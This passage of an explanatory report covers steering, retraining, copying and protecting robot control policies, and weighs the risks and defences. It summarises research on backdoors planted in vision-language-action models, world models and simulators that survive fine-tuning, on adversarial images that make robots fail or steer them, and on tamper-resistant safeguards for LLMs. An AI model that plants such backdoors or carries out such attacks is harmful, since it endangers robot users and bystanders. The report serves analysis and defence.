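Here s sets the steering strength. If s is 0.6, the formula adds 0.8 times the random noise to 0.6 times the chosen direction. The average squared length is 0.64N + 0.36N = N, so the noise keeps its usual length however strong the steering is.

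A random set of 32 noise vectors probably includes a useful one. If 20% of all noise vectors would improve the action in a given state, the chance that none of 32 independent random vectors would improve it is 0.8³², or about 0.08%. This doesn't guarantee that the steering network will find the useful ones.

Across ten combinations of model and simulated task, this method raised average success from 43.0% to 69.2%, while diffusion steering of the action noise raised it to 50.1%. The advantage was less clear on a real robot. Without steering, GR00T N1.7, another general-purpose policy, failed all 20 attempts at two tasks. With this method applied to its action noise, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one task and 4 of 10 at the other, compared with 4 of 10 at each with diffusion steering.

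### Steering from inside the network

Two newer methods improve on noise steering, but neither works through an interface that returns only actions. *Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) uses a second network that chooses the noise and also adds to the policy's internal activations. On a simulated task of moving a can, it reached about 99% success, compared with about 90% for noise steering alone, though the main benefit was faster learning. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) passes the critic's gradients back through the frozen policy.

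Internal changes can also be too large. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a compressed summary of the observation inside the policy. Too large an adjustment gives the rest of the network values far outside those it was trained on.

### Changing the input

A change to the input alone can give an image classifier a new task. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture of squares in the middle of a larger image and trained the border around it so that the network's label gave the number of squares. For example, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

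The same border worked for every picture, so it acted as a program for the new task. The reprogrammed networks counted squares with 98% to almost 100% accuracy, recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, and classified small colour photographs with only 59% to 69% accuracy.

A border can change how the network processes the picture only because the network is nonlinear. If x is the picture, θ is the border and the output is 2x + 3θ, then changing θ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output whatever the picture shows. But if a unit computes ReLU(x + θ), a border of −5 makes its output 0 for any x below 5, so the border can switch units on and off.

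Elsayed and colleagues used the weights to design the borders. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) showed that, at least for text, querying the network can be enough to reprogram it. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), later query-only methods sometimes beat fine-tuning when data were scarce. The same paper notes that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks, so it seems to depend on abilities the network already has. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still described when and why reprogramming works as largely a mystery.

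Nobody appears to have published a comparable result for a control policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues list learning to change the observation or instruction as an open question. A control policy is probably harder to reprogram than a classifier, because each altered action changes the next observation, so the program has to work over a whole sequence. The hopper policy has only 11 inputs and needs nearly all of them to stay upright, so it has too few spare inputs to serve as a border.

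Simpler changes to a policy's inputs can also alter its behaviour. If the hopper policy keeps the torso upright, adding 0.1 radians to the reported torso angle would probably make the hopper lean by about 0.1 radians the other way. This adjusts an existing skill but doesn't create a new one. An attacker can also alter a robot's camera input, usually to make the robot fail.

### How far each method can go

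Noise steering can only select from behaviours that the frozen policy can already produce. In the obstacle example, the policy outputs −0.5 or 0.5. If the obstacle is removed and the arm should now go straight ahead, no choice of noise will produce an action of 0. A policy trained on demonstrations that were all very similar may have few behaviours to select from, and Wagenmaker and colleagues know of no clear way to predict how much steering will help.

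Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested π0.5 on passing a cube from one robot arm to the other. It failed in all 120 simulated attempts and all 10 real ones, so they fine-tuned it on 50 simulated demonstrations before steering it. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 3 of 10 real attempts, and steering raised this to 8 of 10. Repeated failure doesn't always mean the skill is missing, though, since steering produced successful behaviour in GR00T N1.7.

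A residual correction is added to the old policy's output, so it can produce actions outside that policy's range. If the old policy outputs only −0.5 or 0.5, corrections of up to 0.1 allow the arm's action to be anywhere from −0.6 to −0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.6. An action of 0 would require a correction limit of at least 0.5. With a limit that large, random corrections during training could send the arm almost anywhere, and the old policy would provide much less guidance.

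The evidence on which method works better is mixed. Policy Decorator was very successful on its own tasks, but when Wagenmaker and colleagues tried a different residual method on π0 in simulation, it brought no significant improvement. The paper on OGPO, which fine-tunes the whole policy, found that steering and residual methods learn quickly when the old policy already covers good actions but struggle to discover new behaviour.

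All the methods that learn from practice need a reward and many trials in the new task, as fine-tuning by reinforcement learning does. Liu and colleagues ran these trials in a simulation of their robot's workspace, which they reconstructed with help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. They needed no further training on the real robot. Ni and colleagues trained on the real humanoid. One session took 141 episodes, and resetting the scene between attempts took up about a third of the time.

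## What harm can follow, and how much does this route add?

Retraining someone else's control policy can cause accidents, help an attacker or cost the maker money. The evidence for all three comes mostly from simulations and laboratories, and some of it is conjecture. An outside party can often get a similar result more easily, for example by downloading an open model, so this route usually adds less risk than one would expect from the worst cases.

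### The same policy on a different motor

An accident doesn't require an attacker or a damaged network. Suppose a balancing robot has a tilt of x degrees, which changes at each step according to:

x′ = 1.2x + bu

Here x′ is the next tilt, u is the policy's action and b is the strength of the motor. If the policy does nothing, the tilt grows by 20% a step and the robot falls. The maker's policy is u = −0.9x, which gives:

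x′ = (1.2 − 0.9b)x

With the original motor, b is 1 and the factor is 0.3. A tilt of 1 degree shrinks to 0.3 degrees, then to 0.09, and the robot is soon upright.

Suppose the owner fits a motor with b = 2.5. The policy is still the one the maker shipped, but each correction is now too strong. The factor becomes 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05, so a tilt of 1 degree becomes −1.05, then 1.10, then −1.16. The robot rocks from side to side, a little further each time, and after 50 steps it is tilting by more than 11 degrees.

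The robot is stable only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires b to be between about 0.22 and 2.44. A motor with b = 2.4 gives a factor of −0.96, so the rocking slowly dies away. Someone who tested only that motor might not realise how close it was to the limit.

Changing the policy can do the same damage. If retraining for a faster response raised the 0.9 to 2.3, the factor on the original motor would be 1.2 − 2.3 = −1.1.

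### Why the maker's tests and limits don't carry over

The maker tested one policy on one machine, and the results depend on both. In the example, testing at a setting of 0.9 would not reveal what happens at 2.3. A real policy has thousands of weights, and retraining can change its behaviour in situations that the outside party did not mean to affect, as the research on forgetting showed.

Safety limits can fail less visibly. Suppose the action can't go beyond 1 in either direction, and the maker has added a support leg that drops when the tilt passes 4 degrees. With the original motor, the robot can recover from any tilt below 5 degrees. At exactly 5, the strongest action only holds the tilt steady, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. The maker's limit of 4 leaves a margin of 1 degree.

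With a weak replacement motor of b = 0.5, the robot can't recover once its tilt passes 2.5 degrees, because 1.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. The leg doesn't drop until 4 degrees. The robot still balances well from small tilts, with a factor of 0.75, so a quick bench test would probably look fine.

The closest observed cases are mild. Shehata's humanoid trembled and fell because its exported file contained the wrong settings. There seems to be no public account of an injury that investigators traced to an outsider's retraining. The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence of safety, because few people retrain closed policies and an investigator might not think to check for retraining.

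### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

The policy an outside party starts from may already contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Further training sometimes erases most of it.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. The trigger was an ordinary object, such as a blue mug. The table compares their backdoor with an earlier one, BadVLA, after this fine-tuning.

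| Test | Designed to last | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

These scores measure how much the trigger lowers the robot's success rate, with a deduction if the robot also gets worse without the trigger. On one group of simulated tasks, the tampered model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it. A clean model's success rates were 96.9% and 96.2%. The score is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%. A high score shows that the trigger makes the robot fail at its task, but not that the robot does what the attacker wanted.

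The newer backdoor survived fine-tuning because Zhou and colleagues put it in parts of the network that fine-tuning hardly changes. The image-processing part, for example, changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs actions. Freezing the image-processing part to save computing, as Gao and colleagues did with openpilot, would leave a backdoor there unchanged.

Backdoors can also persist in small policies. *UNIDOOR* (2025) describes tests on two standard control problems, with up to 5 million further training steps. Fine-tuning gradually weakened the backdoors but didn't remove them. A more aggressive form of fine-tuning, which varied the learning rate during training, weakened them less and badly damaged normal performance.

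None of these studies reports a backdoor in a robot in ordinary use. An established manufacturer has little reason to plant one, so the risk is probably greater with weights from an unknown third party.

### Tampered simulators, data and world models

An outside party has to replace the maker's training pipeline, often with other people's tools, and an attacker could tamper with any of them. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes a corrupted component of a reinforcement-learning program that passes a backdoor to every policy trained or fine-tuned with it. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor by subtly changing a simulator's physics, without seeing or altering the reward. The researchers triggered the backdoor on real robot hardware.

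A newer route uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. People can use it in place of a simulator or to generate training videos. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies a dishonest supplier of robot recordings. The recordings look harmless, and training on them directly would produce a safe policy. The harm appears only when a world model uses them to generate more data.

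The attack worked from start to finish on a simple navigation task. The researchers altered 5% of the starting states, and a policy trained inside the world model learned to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it performed as well as a normal policy.

The test for vision-language-action models measured only whether the world model would generate videos of dangerous actions, such as putting metal in a microwave. The figures below are averages over nine dangerous objects.

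| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the world model | 42% | 26% |
| Familiar | 15% | 4% |

Without an attack, about 1% of the videos showed the dangerous action. An outside party working on an unusual machine probably falls in the top row. But the generated videos were too poor to train a working policy, with objects appearing from nowhere or the robot gripping them in impossible ways. The supplier in this study also had full access to the world model, which is realistic only if the victim uses a public one.

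The world model itself may contain the backdoor. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three systems that use a world model to choose or learn their actions. The tampered systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance until a particular object came into view and triggered the attacker's behaviour, which sometimes continued after the object was gone. None of the remedies tested removed the backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) discusses the risk of the damage spreading when one tampered world model generates training data for many policies.

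### Misleading inputs prepared on a copy

An attacker who wants to make someone else's machine fail can search a copy of its policy for inputs that mislead it, then try those inputs on the original. Searching on the copy avoids failed attempts on the original that could alert its owner. Behzadan and Hsu showed in CartPole that this can work, and recent research has measured how much different kinds of access help in attacks on larger robot policies.

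*Hidden in Plain Sight* compares attackers who have a policy's weights with attackers who can only query it. Both kinds of attacker place a printed picture in the robot's view. In the main simulated test, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the weights and 86.0% with queries alone. In a harder test, where the attacker prepared the picture on a model trained on different data, the success rates were 100% and 79.3%.

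These figures overstate the attack's effect, because they evidently count any failed task. The failure rate was 23.5% with no picture and 39.5% with an ordinary one. Still, an attacker with only query access roughly doubled the failure rate, and having the weights added another 14 to 21 percentage points. A good copy might provide some of that advantage, but the study didn't test one.

An attacker who has the weights may be able to steer a robot as well as make it fail. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), people steered robots towards targets that the robots' own policies were not pursuing. They reached the targets in every setting tested, covering three simulated tasks and a small wheeled robot in a real building. However, they also had to alter the camera images before the policy received them. Someone with that much access to a machine could probably disrupt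 it in simpler ways.

An attacker may not need to steal a copy of a policy if its maker built it from a public model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes misleading pictures, made using the public OpenVLA model, that almost completely disabled a separately fine-tuned version. Under older attacks, that version still succeeded at 41% to 69% of its tasks on average. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested seven such attacks on OpenVLA in simulation. They prepared the pictures on one group of tasks, and task success was at most 10% on that group and three others.

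These attacks may work less well on policies with a different architecture, so a maker that builds its policy from scratch is probably less exposed to them. A copy would be more useful against a policy built from scratch.

Some robots can be made to behave harmfully without any of this preparation. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers did this to robots controlled by language models, including a commercial four-legged robot, using only carefully worded instructions.

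### Captured military systems

Armies have long studied captured equipment. If a weapon contains a learned policy, whoever recovers it could gain its abilities.

So far, public evidence shows what investigators have learned from captured drones, but not anyone reusing a policy. Ukrainian officials used unencrypted files to learn what the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia could recognise. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, to support the conclusion that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. The intercepted drones had no communication equipment that would let an operator control them, but they had a computer powerful enough to run AI software. Analysts could establish both facts without extracting a neural network.

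Elsewhere, autonomy is more limited. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that helps with particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, rather than making whole systems autonomous. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes American drones as still needing a lot of help from pilots.

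The potential harm could grow as more capable models fit on drones. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that systems as capable as today's leading models are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones. The estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model. The model would also have to be fast and reliable enough for combat, and GovAI found that general-purpose systems still can't match human drone pilots.

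GovAI also suggests that leading AI companies may refuse to let militaries run their models in combat zones because an enemy could steal the weights. A general-purpose model would be more valuable to capture than a small flight controller, which depends on one drone's motors, sensors and software. But a captured copy would fall behind as its original owner kept improving the system. It is conjecture whether capture will spread military AI much faster than public models and ordinary trade in components do.

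### The dispute over copied language models

The largest public argument about copying AI concerns language models. Distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They also wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and greatly reduced the time and cost of developing a leading model.

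China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

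The American and Chinese governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is legitimate. People who follow the companies also disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

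How much distillation adds probably varies by company. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists more than 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for Moonshot and more than 13 million for MiniMax, but it calls DeepSeek's use too small to have more than a negligible effect on its next model.

How much copying adds also depends on the stage of training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose writer's own company uses distillation, argues that copied data mostly provides a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects efforts to block distillation to slow smaller updates soon, while limits on computing power would do more to hold back major new models. The Business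 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot itself expects losing all its overseas computing would stretch the time between major releases from about six months to a year or more, so copying evidently doesn't remove the need for a lot of computing.

The copies may not always be worse than the originals. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House described distilled models as falling short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing one Chinese model's cybersecurity skills.

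### Does the same apply to control policies?

Distilling a language model and cloning a control policy are basically the same operation, since both train a new network on the old one's outputs. Copying first and improving later also works for control policies, as Agarwal and colleagues' Atari experiments showed.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker:

- **Access.** Anyone with an account can send questions to a language model over the internet. Most control policies are inside machines, so a rival has to get hold of a machine and find a way to query its policy. But the maker can't see queries made on a machine it has sold, whereas a company that runs a language model can look for suspicious accounts.
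- **Usefulness of the outputs.** A good answer to a programming question can help train almost any language model. Torques recorded from the hopper policy would be no use for training a two-legged robot.
- **Errors.** A copied language model can give a slightly worse answer and still be useful. In a copied control policy, small errors can compound.

There seems to be no public estimate of what robot makers have lost to copied policies, so any claim of large losses is conjecture. The loss would depend partly on what the copier avoids paying for. A small policy like the hopper's trains so quickly that copying it saves almost nothing. A rival would find it much harder to replace the million minutes of driving that openpilot's maker reported using.

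### How much does this route add?

How much harm this route adds depends on what an outside party could do without the maker's policy. If a hostile party could get an equally capable machine by other means, protecting that policy would prevent little harm.

Someone who wants a robot policy often has alternatives to stealing one. OpenVLA's weights are public, and so are simulators for many common robots. Shehata taught a commercial humanoid a dance from a single video, without anyone else's dance policy. For drones, GovAI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid many of the obstacles that developers face with leading American models. Developers can run them on their own hardware and fine-tune them on military data. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.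 That figure is for general models and may not hold for robot policies, but it suggests that waiting for a comparable open-weight model can be easier than stealing a closed one.

Sometimes, though, the original policy is hard to replace. Training data may be scarce, or the policy may depend on proprietary hardware that public simulators don't model. It may also reflect years of tuning on real machines, as Shehata's dance policy did on a much smaller scale.

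| Aim | Easier alternative | What the original policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| General skill at handling objects | An open vision-language-action model | Probably little, unless the maker has much better data |
| Walking or balancing on a common robot | Training in a public simulator | Some time saved |
| A skill learned from scarce private data | Collecting new data, which may be slow | Potentially a lot |
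| Control of a proprietary machine | Building a simulator of that machine | Potentially a lot |
| Finding or explaining this policy's mistakes | A related public model, if there is one | Often essential |

The case that this route adds much risk is therefore weak when someone just wants a capable robot or drone. It is stronger when a rival lacks the maker's data, and strongest when an attacker wants to make one particular product fail, because a different policy may not make the same mistakes as the product's own. Even that attacker may be able to find those mistakes using a related public model.

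### Repair, investigation and independent research

Many people with good reasons to recover a policy also need that particular policy. The owner of the balancing robot with the b = 2.5 motor could change the policy from u = −0.9x to u = −0.36x. The factor would then be 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, the same as with the original motor. On a real machine, fine-tuning the policy or adding a small correction might do the same job, so the owner wouldn't have to replace it.

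Owners may also need to keep a machine working after its maker stops supporting it. The floor, the load or a sensor may change over the years, and a policy that nobody can update will gradually become less suited to the conditions it runs in. The best evidence that outsiders could provide such support is Gao and colleagues' retraining of openpilot, but they worked in simulation, with published weights, on a product that its maker still supported.

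Accident investigators can use a recovered policy to separate possible causes. Suppose the balancing robot fell, and its log shows tilts of 1, −1.05 and 1.10. Each reading is about −1.05 times the one before. The motor could have been too strong (b = 2.5 with the original policy), or someone could have changed the policy (u = −2.25x with the original motor), since both would produce this pattern. If investigators recover the policy and find it is still u = −0.9x, the motor must be the cause. Real accidents have many more possible causes, but *FIRA*'s simulated drone crashes suggest that a similar approach can work on complicated machines.

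Independent researchers need access for similar reasons. Most of the attacks on large robot policies described above are known because researchers could download and test OpenVLA and similar models. Public weights also help people develop defences. Wang and colleagues used OpenVLA and π0 to test a method that compares where the policy seems to locate the robot's arm with the position measured by the joint sensors. A large difference suggests that something in the camera image is misleading the policy. The method reads the network's internal activations, so researchers could test it on a closed product only if the maker cooperated or they recovered the weights themselves.

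## Which protections exist, technical and legal, and what do they cost?

A manufacturer can make a policy harder to query, read or modify, but can't stop a machine's owner from watching the machine work. Each technical measure blocks a particular kind of access, and most also hinder repairers, investigators and safety researchers.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
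|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits and monitoring | Querying through an interface the maker controls | Recording the machine in normal use | False alarms and delays |
| Random answers to out-of-range inputs | Querying without knowing the input ranges | Recording the machine in normal use | Danger if a real fault triggers them |
| Encryption and secure boot | Reading the stored weights or loading changed ones | Querying the running policy | Owners can't install repairs |
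| Trusted hardware | Reading the weights while the policy runs | Querying the running policy | Slower computation |
| Erasure on tampering | Opening the device | Anything possible from outside the case | A false alarm disables the machine |
| Watermarks | Hiding where a policy came from | Copying and using the policy | Usually small |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Retraining the weights | Running them unchanged | Possibly a weaker policy |

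### Limiting and monitoring queries

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three defences for companies that offer a model as an online service: monitoring queries, altering outputs and restricting access. All three can make the service worse for honest customers.

Rate limits don't suit control policies well, because normal use requires many queries. The hopper needs 125 actions a second, so the limit can't be lower than that. Stealthy Imitation used 5 million queries on the hopper, which would take about 11 hours at this rate. A customer who runs the robot for eight hours a day sends 3.6 million queries daily, so the number of queries doesn't reveal whether someone is copying the policy.

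The content of the queries is more revealing. Consecutive observations from a real hopper are 8 milliseconds apart and must be physically consistent. If the reported torso height changed by half a metre between two of them, the torso would have to be moving at 62.5 metres per second. Randomly generated states would almost always fail a check for this consistency, but readings from a broken sensor might fail it too. The check also wouldn't catch someone who copies the policy by running a real machine.

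Small changes to the output mainly protect against exact extraction. Rounding torques to the nearest 0.001 makes it much harder to compute the weights and would hardly affect how the hopper moves. Behavioural cloning doesn't need that precision, so rounding does little to prevent it. Larger changes make the machine perform worse, as Peng and colleagues found when they altered a robot's actions to hide its training data.

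*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites evidence that planting a backdoor in a model can make later extraction less effective. Adding hidden behaviour to a machine that moves around people seems a serious risk to take for secrecy.

### Random answers to out-of-range queries

Zhuang and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, which copies a policy without knowing the range of each input. The policy's maker knows these ranges, so the defence has the policy return a random action whenever any input falls outside the range seen in training. The table shows the results after 50 million queries. The last two columns give the change in the distance between the attacker's guess and the states the original policy visits, so a negative number means the guess improved.

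| Simulated robot | Copy's share of the original's return, undefended | Defended | Change in distance, undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% | −83% | +6% |
| Two-legged walker | 101% | 7% | −83% | +7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% | −75% | +9% |

The attack moves its guess towards states where the original is hard to imitate. Random actions are the hardest to imitate, which is probably why the guesses drifted the wrong way. The defence also works better because a single out-of-range input triggers it. If each of the hopper's 11 inputs independently has an 80% chance of being in range, all 11 are in range only 0.8¹¹ = 8.6% of the time.

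Zhuang and colleagues chose random actions because a refusal to answer would reveal where the valid range ends. They also argue that the defence doesn't make the policy less useful, since valid queries still get the right answer. This is true only if the machine stays within the conditions it was trained on. A hard push, a slippery floor or a failing sensor can take it outside them, when a good action matters most.

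The balancing robot from the last section shows how bad this can be. Its tilt follows x′ = 1.2x + u, where the action u must stay between −1 and 1, and it can't recover from a tilt of 5 degrees or more. Suppose it never tilted past 3 degrees in training and somebody pushes it to 4, with no support leg to catch it. The ordinary policy applies u = −1, which brings the tilt to 3.8, then 3.56, and the robot recovers. A random action leaves the tilt anywhere between 3.8 and 5.8 degrees. Any action of 0.2 or more brings it to at least 5 degrees, so a single random action has a 40% chance of making the fall unavoidable.

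A fixed safe response, such as cutting the power, would be better in a real fault, but it would reveal the range just as a refusal does. The maker could instead apply the defence only to outside queries and send the machine's own sensor readings directly to the policy. That seems acceptable for a test port or a demonstration server. Random actions are hard to justify when the policy controls a real machine over a network, because the real observations arrive by the same route as the attacker's.

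The defence would also obstruct accident investigators. A crash is likely to involve unusual readings, and an investigator who ran the policy on those readings would get random numbers.

### Locking the device

Makers also lock the device, because the protections above don't help once someone can run the policy without the maker's checks. Encryption at rest keeps stored weights unreadable without a key. Secure boot checks the maker's digital signature on the software at start-up and rejects anything unsigned. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a chip whose memory the rest of the system can't read. Some devices also erase their keys if a sensor detects that someone has opened the case.

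A machine that must run offline, such as a drone starting up in a field with no signal, has to carry everything needed to decrypt its weights, including the key. Encryption therefore leaves a much smaller secret to protect. The hopper policy takes up about 279 kilobytes at ordinary precision, while a typical key takes up 32 bytes, which a chip can protect more easily than a whole network. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) singles out models on local devices as a particular concern because attackers may have physical access to them.

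The maker could avoid storing the key by sending it over the internet each time the machine starts. But then the machine stops working when the connection fails, and stops for good when the maker shuts down the server.

Decryption itself takes little time, since the machine normally does it once. At 100 megabytes a second, decrypting the hopper policy would take about 3 milliseconds. A model with 3.3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 66 seconds. An owner would notice that delay, but it wouldn't slow the robot's movements afterwards.

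Trusted hardware can slow every decision. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) measured this in *DarkneTZ* on a small device running image classifiers. Hiding a single layer in the protected part of the chip added about 3% overhead, and using all of the protected memory added up to 10%. They mainly wanted to prevent membership inference, but the same hardware can hide weights. The larger classifiers didn't fit in the protected memory, so some layers stayed outside, but a policy as small as the hopper's might fit completely.

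For the hopper, 10% more running time would hardly matter. A policy that took 1 millisecond would take 1.1 of the 8 available. But a plasma controller with a limit of 100 microseconds would miss every deadline if its policy already took 95, because the extra 10% would bring it to 104.5.

Locks like these can work, as OnDefend found with DJI's handheld controllers, although side channels may still leak information. But secure boot blocks an owner's repair as well as an attacker's network, because neither has the maker's signature.

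Tamper-triggered erasure makes repairs even harder, since opening the case to change a cable could destroy the policy. It may be worthwhile for a military drone that an enemy could capture, but it makes little sense for a warehouse robot that needs regular maintenance.

### Watermarks in the machine's movements

A watermark is a hidden signal that the maker can detect with a secret key. It can help prove where a policy came from, but it doesn't prevent copying. In an older kind, the maker gives the policy an unusual response to a rare situation. Copies made by cloning tend to lose this response, as Chen and colleagues found with CartPole. Newer methods hide the signal in the random noise that some policies use.

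*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* describes a watermark for policies that add a little randomness to each action. Normally, the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next. The maker instead generates the noise from a secret seed and concentrates it in a secret range of frequencies. Each action on its own has the same probability distribution as before, but over many steps the machine's movements contain a faint pattern that anyone with the seed and frequency range can regenerate.

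An investigator can then film the machine, estimate its speed from the video and compare this with the pattern. The comparison gives a number C between 0 and 1 for each frequency. Under simplifying assumptions:

C² = S / (S + 1)

S is the strength of the watermark divided by the strength of everything else at that frequency, including the robot's ordinary movements and camera noise. C is about 0.71 when the two are equally strong (S = 1) and falls to about 0.45 when the watermark is a quarter as strong as the rest. The maker therefore chooses frequencies at which the robot doesn't normally move much. The comparison doesn't require knowing the robot's physics, as long as the physics stays roughly constant.

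On simulated robots, including HalfCheetah filmed from the side, about 1,000 actions, which took 25 to 50 seconds, were enough to detect the watermark almost perfectly. The method also worked on a real wheeled robot tracked by motion-capture cameras. The watermark barely affected how well the robots did their tasks, and a detector with the wrong key didn't find it. After a crash, investigators might use traffic-camera footage to identify which policy was driving, even if someone had altered the vehicle's logs.

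However, the cameras in these tests were stationary and had a clear view throughout. The policy also has to act randomly, but the deployed hopper policy doesn't, so its maker would have to leave some randomness in, which could make the robot less precise.

### Watermarks in the starting noise

Diffusion and flow policies already use random noise each time they plan a movement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, mix this noise, z, with noise r generated from the secret key:

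z′ = √(1 − β²)·z + β·r

The strength β ranges from 0 to 1. As with the similar steering formula in *LoRN*, the resulting noise has the same spread as ordinary noise at any strength. In the main tests β was 1, so the keyed noise completely replaced the ordinary noise, but in at most five planned movements per run.

To check a suspect robot, the maker runs it and records the commands that reach its motors. On one robot arm, these were only 7 of the model's 32 outputs. The maker then searches for starting noise that would have produced those commands, and measures how closely that noise matches the noise from the real key. Scores for 32 wrong keys show how good a match to expect by chance.

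A single run may not be enough to detect the right key. Suppose wrong keys score 0 on average and the right key scores 1.5, both with a spread of 1. To keep false alarms to 1%, the maker has to require a score of about 2.33, which the right key reaches in only about 20% of runs. If the maker adds up the scores from 16 runs, the right key's total averages 24, with a spread of only 4. The required total is then about 9.3, which the right key almost always exceeds.

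Liu and colleagues tested two models on two sets of simulated tasks. With 16 runs, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations. They aimed for a 1% false alarm rate, but it reached 2.4% in one combination. The robots' success rates changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, quantising or removing some weights, detection stayed at 94% or higher in 11 of 12 tests and fell to 56% in the other. Strongly altering the commands on their way to the motors weakened detection more. In one combination, detection fell below 20% while the robot kept working.

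The method works only if the suspect is still running the maker's sealed package, including its noise generator. When Liu and colleagues trained a new policy on the original's outputs, the hidden watermark didn't carry over, so it wouldn't catch a rival who had cloned the policy. A maker could use the method to catch a customer who resells the package, and could give each customer a different key to identify the reseller.

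A fingerprint uses quirks that the policy already has. Suppose the maker finds 20 unusual states in which independently trained policies are equally likely to lean left or right. The chance that a suspect policy would match the original in all 20 by coincidence is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A coincidental match is much more likely in practice, because real policies trained in the same public simulator share many behaviors.

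### Making weights hard to retrain

Some researchers try to train networks so that later fine-tuning fails. Most of this work is on language models, whose developers want to publish the weights without letting users restore dangerous abilities. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, later in 2024) found that tests can easily make such safeguards look more durable than they are.

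Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat material.

No published work seems to test either approach on a control policy. Filtering wouldn't help much, because it keeps a model from learning something, while a robot's maker usually wants to protect a skill the policy already has. Resistance to all fine-tuning would also block repairs, because adapting the hopper to a weak motor and improving it for a rival product involve the same operation on the weights.

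### Is it legal to take a policy out of a machine you own?

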